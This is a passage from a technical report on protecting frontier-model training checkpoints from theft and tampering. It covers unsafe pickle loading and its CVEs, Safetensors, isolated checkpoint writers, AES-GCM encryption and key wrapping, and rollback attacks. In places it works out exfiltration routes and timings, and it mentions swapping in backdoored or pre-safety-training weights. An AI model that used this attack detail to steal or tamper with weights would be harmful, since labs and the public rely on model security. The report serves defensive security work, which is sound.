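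Users can also extend the allow-list, as PyTorch's *weights only unpickler* explains. If a load fails because a class is missing from the list, NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* advises Megatron-Core users to add the class in their own script. NVIDIA's example is a simple container for command-line settings, which is probably harmless, but allowing such additions lets research code control how strict the loader is. A researcher whose job has failed to start has good reason to add whatever class the error message names, and every addition gives a malicious file more code to call.

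The restricted loader has also had a serious flaw. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a file could run commands even with `weights_only` on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities that rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The person who reported it points out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had treated the setting as safe, so careful users relied on it to stop files from running commands. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0.

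Another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted loader did not properly check a file's instructions or whether its data matched the stated size. A malicious file could corrupt the process's memory and might then run code. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0.

A shorter allow-list does little to prevent this kind of memory corruption, because the weakness is in the loader itself. The restricted loader still has to parse a file in a complicated format that an attacker may have written, and any parsing bug can defeat the restriction. A laboratory can install each fix, but it may hesitate to change its framework in the middle of a months-long run. Nor would those fixes protect it against flaws that a state attacker had found and kept secret.

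PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, treats models as programs and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. By that standard, a checkpoint from a compromised training job is untrusted code even if it is in the laboratory's own store.

### The metadata file and maintenance tools

The `weights_only` setting does not cover every file in a distributed checkpoint. The storage reader in PyTorch 2.7 applies the setting to tensors but opens the `.metadata` file with Python's ordinary `pickle.load`, which has no allow-list. Later releases may have changed this, so a laboratory should check the source of the version it runs.

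In that version, a load starts by reading the index file without any restriction, before it checks the tensors. Every rank reads this file, so a tampered index could run code in all 8,192 processes of the example job. People may well think of the file as harmless because it is tiny compared with the 14 TB it describes and contains no weights in an ordinary save. The narrow S3 policy from the previous section has to let the training job write this file for the save to finish.

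AWS's storage client for S3 imports the same reader, and NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.cached_metadata_filesystem_reader* describes a Megatron-Core class that extends it to keep the metadata in memory between reads. A laboratory that uses either should check how that code parses the index.

Loading items other than tensors can also bypass the restriction. PyTorch's manual, last updated in July 2026, includes an example custom load planner that reads these items with `weights_only=False`. Researchers often start from such examples. A reviewer who sees the setting on for tensors could easily miss the one line that turns it off for other items.

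Small maintenance tools have had the same problem. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe Deserialization in DeepSpeed utility function when loading the model file* (2025) reports an unsafe load in PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library. The affected function combines a sharded checkpoint into a single 32-bit file, so malicious code in the checkpoint could run in the process that assembles the entire model. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31214* describes a similar flaw in a checkpoint-shrinking script, which called `torch.load` without turning on the restriction.

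People run tools like these from their own accounts, often with broad access to storage, and may not think of them as part of the training system. A security review that covers only the training script would miss them.

### Safetensors and what it leaves unsolved

The simplest way to stop a checkpoint from running code is to use a format that contains no instructions. The best-known is Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed for model weights. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in JSON, a text format for structured data. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the bytes, without calling any function specified by the file.

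Hugging Face also tries to make pickle files safer. Its model-sharing website lists each file's imports so that users can look for suspicious ones, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. This is useful for public models, but somebody has to judge each list correctly. Safetensors files have no imports to judge. The code that reads them could still have a memory error, though the format's simplicity makes one less likely.

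Replacing pickle is not enough if the new format can also carry code. Snyk's *vulnerabilities in deep learning file formats* lists safetensors as safe in this respect, but lists ONNX and HDF5, two other common model formats, as able to carry code.

Safetensors also works for distributed training, so a large run does not have to store its tensors with pickle. PyTorch provides Distributed Checkpoint (DCP) readers and writers for the format. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.distributed.checkpoint* describes a library for sharded checkpoints built on safetensors.

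Besides tensors, a resumed run needs its position in the training data, the state of its random number generators, and an index of the shards. If any of these is stored in a pickle file, loading that file can run code even if all the weights are in safetensors. To prevent this, a laboratory would have to store them in a data-only format such as JSON and set the loader to accept only that format and safetensors.

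Safetensors does not encrypt the weights, so anyone who can read the file can use them. The format does not authenticate the weights either. An attacker with write access could replace them with a version trained to misbehave on certain inputs, and the file would load normally. Authenticated encryption would reveal such a change, but an attacker could still substitute an old checkpoint unless the loader knew which one was the latest.

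The model's own Python code also remains a risk. Using a weights file requires code that defines the layers, and a malicious layer can read the weights as soon as they load. PyTorch's security policy recommends distributing weights and code separately, which at least lets a laboratory review the code without treating every new checkpoint as a new program.

A laboratory must load each existing pickle checkpoint one last time to convert it. It should do this in an isolated process that has no network connection, can read only that checkpoint, and can write only to a temporary directory. Malicious code in the checkpoint could still alter the converted weights, but it could not access other models or send anything out.

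## Separate writer processes and what they isolate

A laboratory could take the storage credentials away from research code by giving them to a separate program that writes the checkpoints. Many training jobs already use a similar background process, which framework developers built to save time. It shares so much with the training process that it protects very little, but it is a useful starting point for a writer that does protect the credentials.

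### Why saving moved to the background

In a blocking save, every accelerator waits until the storage system has received the last byte. If the running example saved every half hour and each save took two minutes, its 8,192 accelerators would sit idle for 96 minutes a day. This would waste about 13,000 accelerator-hours daily, even though only 256 of the accelerators have anything to write.

Saving less often reduces the waiting, but the job then loses more work at each failure. In a post on large training jobs, PyTorch adds up the time lost to loading after a failure, saving checkpoints, and repeating computation. Saves that take less time from training also reduce the repeated computation, because the job can save more often. For a job that fails every hour, PyTorch calculates that its faster checkpointing recovers up to 9 percentage points of the running time.

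Asynchronous saves stop training only for staging, which makes the pause much shorter. In an early test with a 7-billion-parameter model, IBM's researchers cut the average pause from 148.8 seconds to 6.3, according to PyTorch.

### From threads to processes

PyTorch's first version of the asynchronous save used a single background thread in the training process, and a thread is still PyTorch's default.

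A thread is simpler than a separate process, but it competes with the training loop for time to run Python code. Python normally lets only one thread in a process run Python code at a time, and the training loop has to run Python code to send work to the accelerators. *6x faster Async Checkpointing in PyTorch, using Cached Plans, no GIL contention* (Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 1,856 GPUs. Staging blocked training for only 0.78 seconds, but throughput then fell to less than half of normal and took about seven minutes to recover.

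Wright and colleagues moved the background work to a separate process and reused the save plan from one checkpoint to the next. The work then took about 67 seconds instead of 436. Throughput still fell to a little over half its normal rate, but only for about a minute. The first save remained slow because the job had to start the process and make the plan. Because they made both changes at once, their test does not show how much the separate process contributed.

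PyTorch's test with a 405-billion-parameter model on 432 GPUs comes closer to separating the two. Reusing plans and metadata cut the training time lost to each save from 18.5 seconds to 5.5. A separate process and a faster kind of host memory together cut it to 1.5. The time to finish a save rose slightly, from about 126 seconds to 135, so the staged plaintext probably stayed in host memory for about as long as before.

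PyTorch also tried saving to storage inside the training machines, which cut the time to finish a save to about 47 seconds. Saving there puts plaintext copies on the hosts that run research code, where a process may be able to read them without a network credential.

### NVIDIA's resiliency extension

The NVIDIA Resiliency Extension is an add-on library that helps PyTorch jobs survive faults. NVIDIA's *Async Checkpointing* gives the purpose of its background process as "efficient, non-blocking checkpointing". The library splits a save into the same planning, writing and finalization phases as Megatron-Core, and its public source code shows where each phase runs:

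1. Planning runs in the training processes. Each rank goes through its state dict, and the ranks agree on who writes what.
2. Writing runs in a background process, one for each rank that saves. This process copies the tensors from the GPU to host memory and then writes them to storage.
3. Finalization runs in the training processes again. The ranks pool their results, and rank 0 writes the metadata file.

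A separate process writes all the tensors, but the training process on rank 0 still needs permission to write to the store because it finalizes the checkpoint. If a laboratory moved the credentials from the training process to the writer, no save would finish.

To start a save, the trainer (the training process) puts a request on a queue. The request is a Python object that includes the function the writer should call and its arguments. Python serializes it with pickle, the same format that lets a checkpoint run code when somebody loads it. The writer uses two more queues to report when it has finished staging and when it has finished the save. NVIDIA's *Usage guide* explains that the request carries handles to GPU memory instead of the tensors. The writer uses these handles to read the trainer's tensors directly.

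NVIDIA's earlier version forked a new process for each save. A forked process begins with a copy of everything in its parent's memory, including any passwords or tokens. NVIDIA has deprecated that version, and the current one spawns a fresh Python interpreter and keeps it for the whole run. Megatron-Core has its own version of this code, and its persistent writer is off by default, according to NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.async_utils*.

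### The writer in Cosmos 3

*Cosmos 3* (2026), an NVIDIA technical report, describes a similar design and measures its benefit in real training runs, with figures for two models, Cosmos3-Nano and the larger Cosmos3-Super. Both belong to a family of models that can process and generate text, images, video, audio and actions, for use in robots and other physical systems.

The training program spawns a long-lived child process when it sets up checkpointing, and the two communicate through queues. The child joins the other ranks' children in a process group, which is a set of processes that can exchange data. It then waits for a save request or a signal to stop.

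The child processes communicate through Gloo, a library for communication between CPUs, while the training processes use NCCL, NVIDIA's equivalent for GPUs. The child processes can therefore coordinate a save plan without interrupting the GPUs or competing with their traffic. They do this only for the first save. Later saves can reuse the plan because it depends on the tensors' names, shapes and layout, which stay the same while their values change. NVIDIA reports that this cuts checkpointing overhead by about 60%.

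NVIDIA compared the design with blocking saves every 30 minutes.

| Model | Mean save time | Shortest and longest save | Reduction in total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano | 72 s | 43 s and 250 s | 4% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 167 s | 40 s and 736 s | 9% |

These gains are about as large as they could be. The mean save times are 4.0% and 9.3% of 30 minutes, so background saving must have hidden nearly all of the delay. A job that saved once an hour would gain roughly half as much.

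NVIDIA also changed how it stores tensors that are duplicated across ranks. By default, PyTorch spreads these tensors over many files, and every rank has to read all of those files when it loads. Cosmos 3 puts them in the file of the lowest-numbered rank that holds them, usually rank 0, so each rank reads only that file and its own. NVIDIA made the change to speed up loading, but it would also let a laboratory limit each rank's read access to those two files, as long as the job kept the same layout.

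### What the trainer and the writer share

All these systems save checkpoints in a separate process for speed. Their developers don't present that process as a security boundary, and the source code of NVIDIA's extension shows that it isn't one.

| Resource | Background thread | NVIDIA's spawned process |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Same | Same |
| Host memory | Same | Separate, but the trainer can often inspect it |
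| Accelerator memory | Same | Any tensor for which the trainer sends a handle |
| Environment variables | Same | A copy from the trainer |
| Storage credentials | Same | Same |
| Python packages | Same | Loaded again from the same installation |
| Code that performs the save | Any code in the process | The function in the trainer's request |

NVIDIA's code lowers the writer's CPU priority at startup and can also change its disk priority, but it does not switch the writer to another user account or remove any of its permissions. A Linux process runs under its parent's account by default, so the trainer and the writer can open the same files. Many Linux systems also let a process attach a debugger to its children, so research code could read a credential from the writer's memory even if the trainer had never held it.

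The credentials are usually easier to find than that. NVIDIA's guide for S3, for example, tells users to put the access key and secret key in environment variables, which the spawned process inherits from the trainer. The guide's example uses one storage profile for both saving and loading, so the same keys must be able to read and write checkpoints.

The writer process also runs research code. When Python spawns a process, it normally imports the main script again, along with the packages that the script imports at the top. A compromised charting library imported there could therefore run in both processes with no extra work by the attacker.

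An attacker who controls the trainer doesn't need this, because each request specifies which function the writer runs, and the attacker can send a different function. A compromised writer could also damage the live model, because the GPU handles let it change the trainer's tensors as well as read them.

*Cosmos 3* does not mention separate accounts or credentials for its child processes, and Python's spawn method provides neither. But the child processes build the save plan themselves, which would make them easier to separate from the trainer.

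### Requirements for an isolated writer

The requirements in this part are derived from the sharing described above, not from a published design. Each one removes something that the trainer and the writer now share.

The writer needs its own user account or, better, its own virtual machine. A separate account stops the trainer from opening the writer's files or attaching a debugger to it, but the two processes would still share a Linux kernel, and the adversary assumed in the draft SL5 standard may well know of a flaw in it. A virtual machine has its own kernel. In either case, the cluster's job scheduler should start the writer, because a trainer that started it could also control what it runs.

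Only the writers should have the storage credentials. The laboratory has to remove the keys from the trainer's environment and stop the trainer from requesting temporary credentials for any role attached to the machine. It also has to move finalization into the writers, so that the trainer doesn't need to contact the store. The writers could form their own group, as NVIDIA's child processes do, and confirm that all 256 shards have arrived before one of them writes the metadata file.

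The writer's code should be small and change rarely. It has to copy bytes from a buffer to the store, check their length and report whether the write succeeded. None of this requires PyTorch or any research package, and the writer should never unpickle anything it receives from the trainer. The storage client would probably be the largest part to review. Researchers could no longer supply their own storage writers, but they could still rename or convert tensors before passing them to the writer.

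The buffer should carry data in one direction. The trainer copies its shard into the buffer, which the writer can read but not change. The writer sends back only a short status code. It gets no GPU handles, so it cannot alter the live model. If the data starts with a header that gives sizes and positions, the writer should make a private copy of the header before checking it. Otherwise, a compromised trainer could change the header between the check and the write.

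A save request should contain only a run number and a step number, with no path, storage address or function. The writer builds the path itself, checks that the run number matches the run the scheduler started it for, and refuses any step it has already saved. A compromised trainer then cannot redirect a save to another bucket or overwrite a good checkpoint with a bad one.

Because the save plan rarely changes, the laboratory could also approve it at the start of a run and give the writer a copy. The writer could then reject a save of the wrong size. A network monitor could use the approved plan to calculate how much traffic to expect, without relying on the training job.

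Restarts need a similar reader process, with its own account and read-only credentials, which would copy the run's latest checkpoint into the trainer's memory. The trainer could then resume without being able to browse older checkpoints or those of other runs.

### The design against the four routes

When isolated processes handle both writing and reading checkpoints, the research code holds no storage credentials. A compromised package in the trainer therefore has no key or token to steal, so it cannot download checkpoints that its own job never loaded.

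A separate writer process leaves the weights in the trainer's memory exposed. The trainer still computes with plaintext weights and copies them into the buffer itself, so malicious code can read them at any training step without waiting for a save. To prevent this, the laboratory also has to move the process that holds the weights out of the reach of research code.

The writer does make it harder to send the stolen weights out. At present, the trainer's heavy traffic to storage can conceal a theft. Once only the writer can use the path to storage, the laboratory can limit the trainer's other outgoing connections to what logs and measurements require. It has to enforce the limit somewhere the trainer cannot change it, such as the network card or the software that runs the virtual machines.

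The limit must also apply to the job as a whole. If each of the 1,024 hosts could send 10 megabits per second, the malicious code could divide the 2 TB among them and send it all in about 26 minutes, while a single host would need eighteen days. The accelerators still need their fast network for training, so that network must not connect to anything else.

Moving checkpoint writes to a separate process does not make the stored files any safer. Storage administrators, backup systems and any evaluation job with permission can still read them, and because the files are unencrypted, anyone who obtains one can use the weights immediately. The writer would be a good place to encrypt the files, because it could keep the data keys out of the trainer's memory.

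### Failures, slow storage and host memory

An isolated writer adds another part that can fail, stops training when storage is slow, and uses a great deal of host memory. Asynchronous saving already has most of these drawbacks.

Failed writes are fairly easy to handle. In NVIDIA's extension, every rank reports its results at the start of finalization. If any rank reports a failure, the extension does not write the metadata file and raises an error on every rank. Isolated writers could follow the same rule.

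A writer that dies without reporting anything is harder to handle. NVIDIA's trainer waits for messages from the writer with no time limit and does not check while it waits whether the writer is still running, so the next save may hang until something else stops the job. NVIDIA provides a function that kills the writers so that the next save starts new ones, but research code should not be able to kill an isolated writer. Instead, the scheduler would have to check regularly that each writer is responding and restart any that is not.

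The trainer may also fail before the writer. NVIDIA warns that the scheduler should clean up the writer and its child processes when a job ends. A leftover process could keep plaintext weights in memory after the job appears to be over. If all 256 shards were already in their buffers when the trainer crashed, isolated writers could complete the checkpoint without it and then erase the buffers. NVIDIA's current design cannot do this because finalization needs the training processes.

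Slow storage eventually affects training in any asynchronous design. NVIDIA's writer stages a checkpoint only after it has finished writing the previous one. The trainer waits for staging, so if the previous write is still running when a save is due, training stops until that write finishes. The longest Cosmos3-Super save took 736 seconds, which is no problem with 30 minutes between saves. If the job saved every ten minutes, that save would delay the next one by more than two minutes, and all the accelerators would wait.

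An isolated writer could instead reject a save request while it is busy, and the job could skip that save and continue. The job would then lose more work if it failed before the next save. That seems acceptable for an occasional slow write, but repeated rejections should trigger an alert to an engineer, because otherwise the job could run for hours without a usable checkpoint.

Staging needs the same amount of host memory wherever the writer runs. In the running example, a staged copy takes about 437 GB on each of the 32 hosts that save. If the next save began staging before the writer had finished, a host would need 875 GB. PyTorch puts staged tensors in shared memory by default so that another process can read them. A writer under a different account could read the same buffer if the buffer's permissions allowed it. A virtual machine that cannot share memory with the trainer would need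 its own copy. Making that copy would take about nine seconds at 50 GB per second, but could happen in the background.

Isolation itself adds mostly engineering and operational work. The laboratory has to build and review the writer, move finalization into it, restrict the network, and supervise the writer on every host that saves. Spreading each save over all 32 groups would reduce the staged data in memory to about 14 GB per host, but the laboratory would then have to run writers on all 1,024 hosts.

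## Encrypting checkpoints and controlling the keys

Encryption makes a stolen checkpoint useless to anyone without the key. The program that encrypts the checkpoint has to hold both the key and the plaintext, so the protection depends heavily on where a laboratory runs that program.

### Where encryption happens

The easiest option is to let the storage service encrypt the checkpoints, as S3 does by default. Some services also accept the customer's own keys. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, offers this for its object store, but its service still encrypts and decrypts the data. With either kind of key, the encryption protects against a stolen disk but not against a compromised storage service or training job.

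If the laboratory encrypts the checkpoint before uploading it, the store holds only ciphertext. Storage administrators, and anyone who finds a backup or forgotten copy, can then learn little from it without the keys. The training process could encrypt the checkpoint, for instance through PyTorch's experimental transforms, or the isolated writer from the previous section could.

| Who encrypts | Where the keys are | Who can still read the weights |
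|---|---|---|
| Storage service | In the service | Research code, the service and its authorized readers |
| Training process | Beside the research code | Research code, and anyone to whom it leaks a key |
| Isolated writer | In the writer | Research code, from live tensors only, and the writer |

Research code can read the live tensors in all three cases, but the isolated writer at least keeps the keys away from it.

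### Authenticated encryption

An attacker with write access to the store may want to alter the weights instead of reading them. Authenticated encryption hides data and also reveals changes to it. A widely used scheme is AES-GCM, which Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specified for the US standards institute NIST. It takes four inputs:

- a secret key;
- a nonce, which is a number used only once with that key;
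- the plaintext;
- associated data, which stays readable but which nobody can change unnoticed.

AES-GCM produces ciphertext of the same length as the plaintext and a short tag, usually 16 bytes. If anyone has changed the ciphertext, the associated data or the tag, decryption returns an error instead of the plaintext.

The scheme uses the key and nonce to generate a stream of random-looking bytes, then combines the stream with the plaintext by XOR, an operation that cancels itself when applied twice. If two checkpoints use the same key and nonce, they also use the same stream S:

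C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If two checkpoints are encrypted with the same key and nonce, combining their ciphertexts with XOR cancels the keystream. An attacker who knows one plaintext, such as the public model from which a fine-tuning run started, can then calculate the other. Reuse also helps an attacker forge authentication tags. Dworkin warns that it can destroy the encryption scheme's security "almost entirely". *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, 2025), a draft guide for internet protocols, limits each pair of key and nonce to one use.

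Training jobs could easily reuse a nonce with the same key by accident. If a job keeps its nonce counter in the checkpoint, a crash will return the counter to an old value, and the job will encrypt new weights with nonces it has already used. If 256 ranks shared a key and all started counting from zero, they would repeat each other's nonces during the first save. Generating a fresh random key for every tensor at every save avoids both problems. For applications that cannot guarantee unique nonces, Günther suggests AES-GCM-SIV, a variant that tolerates some reuse.

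AES-GCM can encrypt at most 2^36 − 32 bytes (about 64 GiB, or 68.7 GB) in one message, according to a correction to an internet standard by Smith (2017) in *RFC Errata*. A 54.7 GB shard from the running example fits, at 80% of the limit. If the job split each copy of the model among 128 ranks instead of 256, each shard would be 109 GB and would not fit. A JAX process that holds a whole host's 437 GB would have more than six times the limit.

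Even a shard that fits is better encrypted in pieces. A loader should not use any plaintext before it has checked the authentication tag, and with one tag per shard it would have to read all 54.7 GB first, though a job that changes its layout may need only a few rows of a tensor. Google's *Ich möchte große Dateien oder Datenstreams verschlüsseln*, a German page about its Tink encryption library, recommends a streaming scheme for most files, with a key type whose name indicates 1 MB segments.

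The total amount of data under one key matters less. Günther bounds an attacker's chance of telling AES-GCM ciphertext from random noise by

(s + q + 1)² ÷ 2^129,

where s is the number of 16-byte blocks and q the number of messages. A 14 TB checkpoint has about 8.75 × 10^11 blocks, which gives a chance of roughly 1 in 10^15. For 720 checkpoints under one key, it rises to about 1 in 1.7 billion, and telling ciphertext from noise is still a long way from recovering weights. The case for many keys therefore rests mainly on avoiding repeated nonces and limiting what each reader can open.

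Key length calls for more caution when the adversary is a state. Günther estimates that 2^80 AES operations could cost less than $1 million in 2025 and would give a 2^-48 chance of finding a 128-bit key. The adversary in the draft SL5 standard has a thousand times that budget, which raises the chance of finding a single key to about 1 in 275 billion. A 256-bit key practically eliminates that risk for little extra computation.

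NIST is revising the AES-GCM standard. It plans to drop tags shorter than 96 bits and proposes a wider variant for larger amounts of data (*Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026). Neither change gives a laboratory that uses full 128-bit tags a reason to wait for the revision.

### Data keys and wrapping keys

A checkpoint with a separate key for each tensor has far too many keys to manage by hand. The usual solution is to encrypt the keys as well and store them with the data:

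1. The writer generates a random data key for a tensor, or for the piece of it in one shard.
2. It encrypts the tensor with the data key.
3. It encrypts the data key with a wrapping key, which produces a wrapped key.
4. It stores the wrapped key, the nonces and the tags beside the ciphertext, then erases the data key.
5. A reader later sends the wrapped key to a key service, the system that holds the wrapping keys. The service checks whether this reader may open this checkpoint and, if so, returns the data key.
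6. The reader decrypts the tensor and checks its tag.

Suppose the example model has 2,000 weight tensors, each stored in four forms (bf16, the fp32 master copy and Adam's two averages), and 256 ranks each save a piece of every form. If each piece has its own data key, a checkpoint has about 2 million data keys. Each writer could wrap its data keys with an intermediate key and have the key service handle only the intermediate key, which would avoid 2 million requests to the service. A full load would then need 256 keys from the service.

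Wrapping also makes it quick to replace a wrapping key, because the laboratory has to re-encrypt only the small data keys, not the 14 TB. This works well for routine maintenance but is inadequate after a theft, because someone who has copied the wrapped keys and the old wrapping key can recover the data keys, which still decrypt the files. After a suspected leak, the laboratory has to re-encrypt the tensors with new data keys or delete them. Neither step protects ciphertext that has already been copied elsewhere.

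### CryptoTensors

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to model files. It extends Safetensors, the data-only format, so that existing software can load encrypted models with few changes. It is meant to let a company distribute a finished model, even through a public website, while controlling who can run it.

A CryptoTensors file keeps the Safetensors layout, including the readable header, and adds four fields to that header:

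| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Key information | Identifiers and locations of the wrapping key and the signing key |
| Encryption | Each tensor's wrapped data key, nonces and tags |
| Policy | Rules for loading the file and releasing its key |
| Signature | A digital signature over the rest of the header |

Each encrypted tensor has its own random data key, and one master key wraps all the data keys. The ciphertext occupies the same positions as the plaintext, so a loader can find any tensor from the header without decrypting the others. This preserves lazy loading, in which a program reads a tensor only when it needs it. The library decrypts each tensor on first use and keeps the plaintext in memory for reuse.

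To open a file, the loader fetches the signing key, verifies the header and evaluates the local part of the policy. It then sends the header and measurements of its own environment to the key service. The service verifies the signature again, evaluates the remote part of the policy and, if the loader passes, returns the master key.

Only the remote check offers much protection against research code, because the local one runs inside the loader and a compromised process can skip it. The header also gives the signing key's location. A forger could write a header that points to their own key, so the loader and the service should accept only signing keys that the laboratory has approved.

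Zhu and colleagues tested six models on one server. The results for the largest, with 32 billion parameters and about 65 GB of weights, were:

| Measurement | Safetensors | Encrypted CryptoTensors |
|---|---|---|
| Save with PyTorch | 77 s | 150 s |
| Peak memory during that save | 131 GB | 197 GB |
| Load with PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95 s |
| Load with NumPy | 41 s | 95 s |
| Load into vLLM, an inference program | 7.6 s | 112 s |
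| Output speed in vLLM | 43.1 tokens/s | 42.9 tokens/s |

The 1.6-second load makes encryption look slower than it is. The server's hard disk cannot read 65 GB in that time, so the operating system must have already had the file in memory. The extra minute and a half is real, but encryption itself accounts for very little of it. When Zhu and colleagues timed a save of one tensor of about 300 MiB, encrypting the file added 0.21 seconds, with 78% of that spent copying the tensor to a second buffer and 22% on the encryption itself. They describe the code as a minimal change to Safetensors and plan to remove the redundant copies.

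A later library based on the paper, also called CryptoTensors, has a second version of the format that encrypts each tensor in 2 MiB chunks. The library also has functions for rewrapping an existing file's keys.

### What a training run would need to change

A training run that saves every half hour encrypts 48 checkpoints a day and may never load most of them, whereas a company encrypts a finished model once and its customers load it many times. Memory is therefore a bigger concern. Each saving host already has 437 GB staged, so the 50% increase that Zhu and colleagues measured would take another 219 GB. Encrypting in small chunks needs only a few megabytes of working space.

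A more serious difference is that the same master key wraps and unwraps the individual keys, so a program that can save an encrypted checkpoint can also open every earlier one under that master key. A reader that passes the policy check also receives the master key. If one master key covers a whole run, an evaluation job with permission for one checkpoint can therefore open them all. A training run needs a key service that unwraps individual keys and never releases the master key.

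The policy on who can load a checkpoint should also move from the checkpoint file to the key service. The saver writes and signs the policy in the file, so a compromised saver could allow anyone to load the checkpoint. Even a correct policy can become outdated, for example when the laboratory wants to withdraw access it granted months earlier. Staff can change rules in the key service without touching the stored files.

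Customers' software needs to read the header, but the tensor names and shapes in it may reveal too much about an unreleased model. A laboratory could encrypt the header with a separate key, although tools that only inspect the layout would then need permission to read it.

Zhu and colleagues also let users encrypt only some tensors. Encrypting 10% of them added about 5% to the saving time. They did not test whether a thief could repair a model missing those tensors. Partial encryption is even riskier for a checkpoint because it contains every weight twice. Encryption is fast enough that there is little reason to leave any tensors unencrypted.

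An attacker may be able to tamper with encrypted weights if the header is not signed. According to CoreWeave's *Tensorizer*, for example, the Tensorizer model format encrypts and authenticates each chunk of weights independently. It neither encrypts nor authenticates the tensors' names, shapes and sizes, and it does not detect reordered or truncated chunks. An attacker could therefore swap two chunks of a matrix without being able to read them, and both would still pass their checks. The CryptoTensors signature prevents this by fixing each tensor's position and tag, but it covers only one file, and the example checkpoint has 256 shard files.

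### Saving without being able to decrypt

A laboratory can let a program save checkpoints that the program cannot open later. It can do this with standard public-key encryption, in which anyone with the public key can encrypt but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt.

The writer receives only the public key, and the private key stays in the key service. At each save, the writer generates new data keys, encrypts the tensors with them, wraps the keys with the public key and erases the unwrapped copies. An attacker who breaks into the writer at save 960 can read that save and later ones, but can't use the writer to decrypt the first 959 because it holds neither their data keys nor the private key.

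A key service with a symmetric wrapping key can give similar protection if it lets writers request new data keys but not unwrap old ones, but the service must then be available for every save. With a public key, saving continues while the service is down, and the service does not have the data key until somebody asks to load the checkpoint.

Even with public-key encryption, the isolated writer is still needed, and it should generate the data keys itself without taking random numbers from the trainer. A trainer that did the encryption would hold only the data keys for tensors it already has in plaintext, but malicious code in the trainer could leak those keys to a thief, who could then collect the ciphertext from a poorly protected backup. The code could also derive the keys from a number the thief already knows, and then it would not have to send anything. The checkpoint would still look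 and load normally.

A large quantum computer could break many older public-key schemes. A state could copy encrypted checkpoints now and decrypt them once it has such a computer, so the laboratory should wrap its keys with a scheme designed to resist quantum attacks. AES with 256-bit keys is much less vulnerable.

### Resuming through an authorized loader

With write-only encryption, a training job cannot read its own checkpoints after a crash, so the isolated reader from the previous section must read them as an authorized loader.

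The loader reads the ciphertext and sends the wrapped keys to the key service, along with proof of its identity, the run number and which checkpoint to load. It uses the keys it receives to decrypt the tensors, checks the tensors, copies the plaintext into the trainer's memory and erases the keys. Attestation, which is signed hardware evidence of the running code, could make the proof of identity much stronger.

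The service has to answer some requests without waiting for a person. The example job fails about once a day, and each hour of waiting would cost 8,192 accelerator-hours. A workable set of rules might be:

| Request | Condition | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Resume a run | Its latest checkpoint, on hosts assigned to that run | None |
| Evaluate a checkpoint | bf16 weights of one checkpoint, for a limited time | None |
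| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A stated reason | Two people |
| Change these rules | A stated reason | Two people |

The evaluation rule works if the writers use one intermediate key for the bf16 weights and another for the master copy and optimizer state. Evaluation jobs then cannot decrypt the other 12 TB, even if their credentials let them download it.

Nobody can use the downloaded files without requesting a key, and the service ties each request to a job and a purpose. The service therefore also has a record of who opened which files, which storage traffic alone cannot provide.

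The loader cannot protect a checkpoint after loading it, because research code can read the weights in the trainer's memory. The scheme also depends on the key service. An attacker who controls that service, or who can make the scheduler assign a malicious job to the main run, can obtain the keys through the normal procedure.

### Substitution and rollback

An attacker with write access to the store could replace shard 12 of Tuesday's checkpoint with Monday's version, along with its wrapped keys. Every shard would still decrypt correctly, but the model would mix weights from both days.

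Associated data can prevent this. For each chunk, the writer includes the run number, save number, shard number, tensor name and position. The loader builds the same list from its own request, not from labels in the file. If it requests save 960 and receives a chunk from save 912, the lists differ and the tag check fails. BorgBackup, an open-source backup program, similarly ties each stored chunk to its identifier. Its developers note that a compromised client with the key could still write false content under a valid identifier, and the same is true of a compromised checkpoint writer.

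Public-key wrapping adds a risk of forgery. Since the wrapping key is public, an attacker could generate data keys, encrypt different weights with all the correct labels, and wrap the keys properly. The writers therefore also have to sign the checkpoints they save.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a single signed manifest that lists a hash (a short fingerprint) of every file in a model. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) says that producers can hash files in parallel and hash portions of extremely large files separately. It advises signing a model as soon as possible after it is created and verifying it just before loading. In the example, each writer would hash its own shard, and one writer would sign the list of 256 hashes once all had finished.

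The attacker can still replace the manifest itself. BorgBackup once had this weakness because its manifest always has the same identifier, so tying data to identifiers could not protect it. According to BorgBackup, version 1.0.9 added separate authentication for the manifest. But a signature does not expire, so an old manifest with its old shards will pass every check described so far.

Such a rollback could erase weeks of the laboratory's training. It could also restore a version from before safety training, or one with a flaw that the attacker knows how to exploit. To detect it, the laboratory needs a record of each run's latest save number and manifest hash in a place that storage administrators cannot change. The record takes less than 100 bytes. The key service could hold it and require approval before releasing keys for any other checkpoint.

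The writers should update the record only after the store has confirmed every shard and the manifest. If the job crashes before then, the previous checkpoint remains the latest and the job can resume from it. Repairs to the key service must also not roll the record back. Restoring the service from last week's backup, for example, would make last week's checkpoint the latest again.

Engineers sometimes deliberately restart training from an earlier checkpoint, for instance when the model's error suddenly rises. The job then repeats some training steps and can produce two different checkpoints for the same step. These share a step number, but a separate save number that increases with every save distinguishes them.

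### What encryption costs in time

If all 1,024 hosts shared the work of saving, each would encrypt 13.7 GB. Zhu and colleagues encrypted their 300 MiB tensor in 0.0458 seconds, or about 6.8 GB/s, but do not state how many processor cores they used. LMCache (2026), a project that stores intermediate results from inference, gives a broadly similar rate of 4–8 GB/s per core for AES with 128-bit keys, but does not describe a test behind that figure.

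| Basis | Rate | 13.7 GB per host | 54.7 GB shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, encryption only | 6.8 GB/s | 2 s | 8 s |
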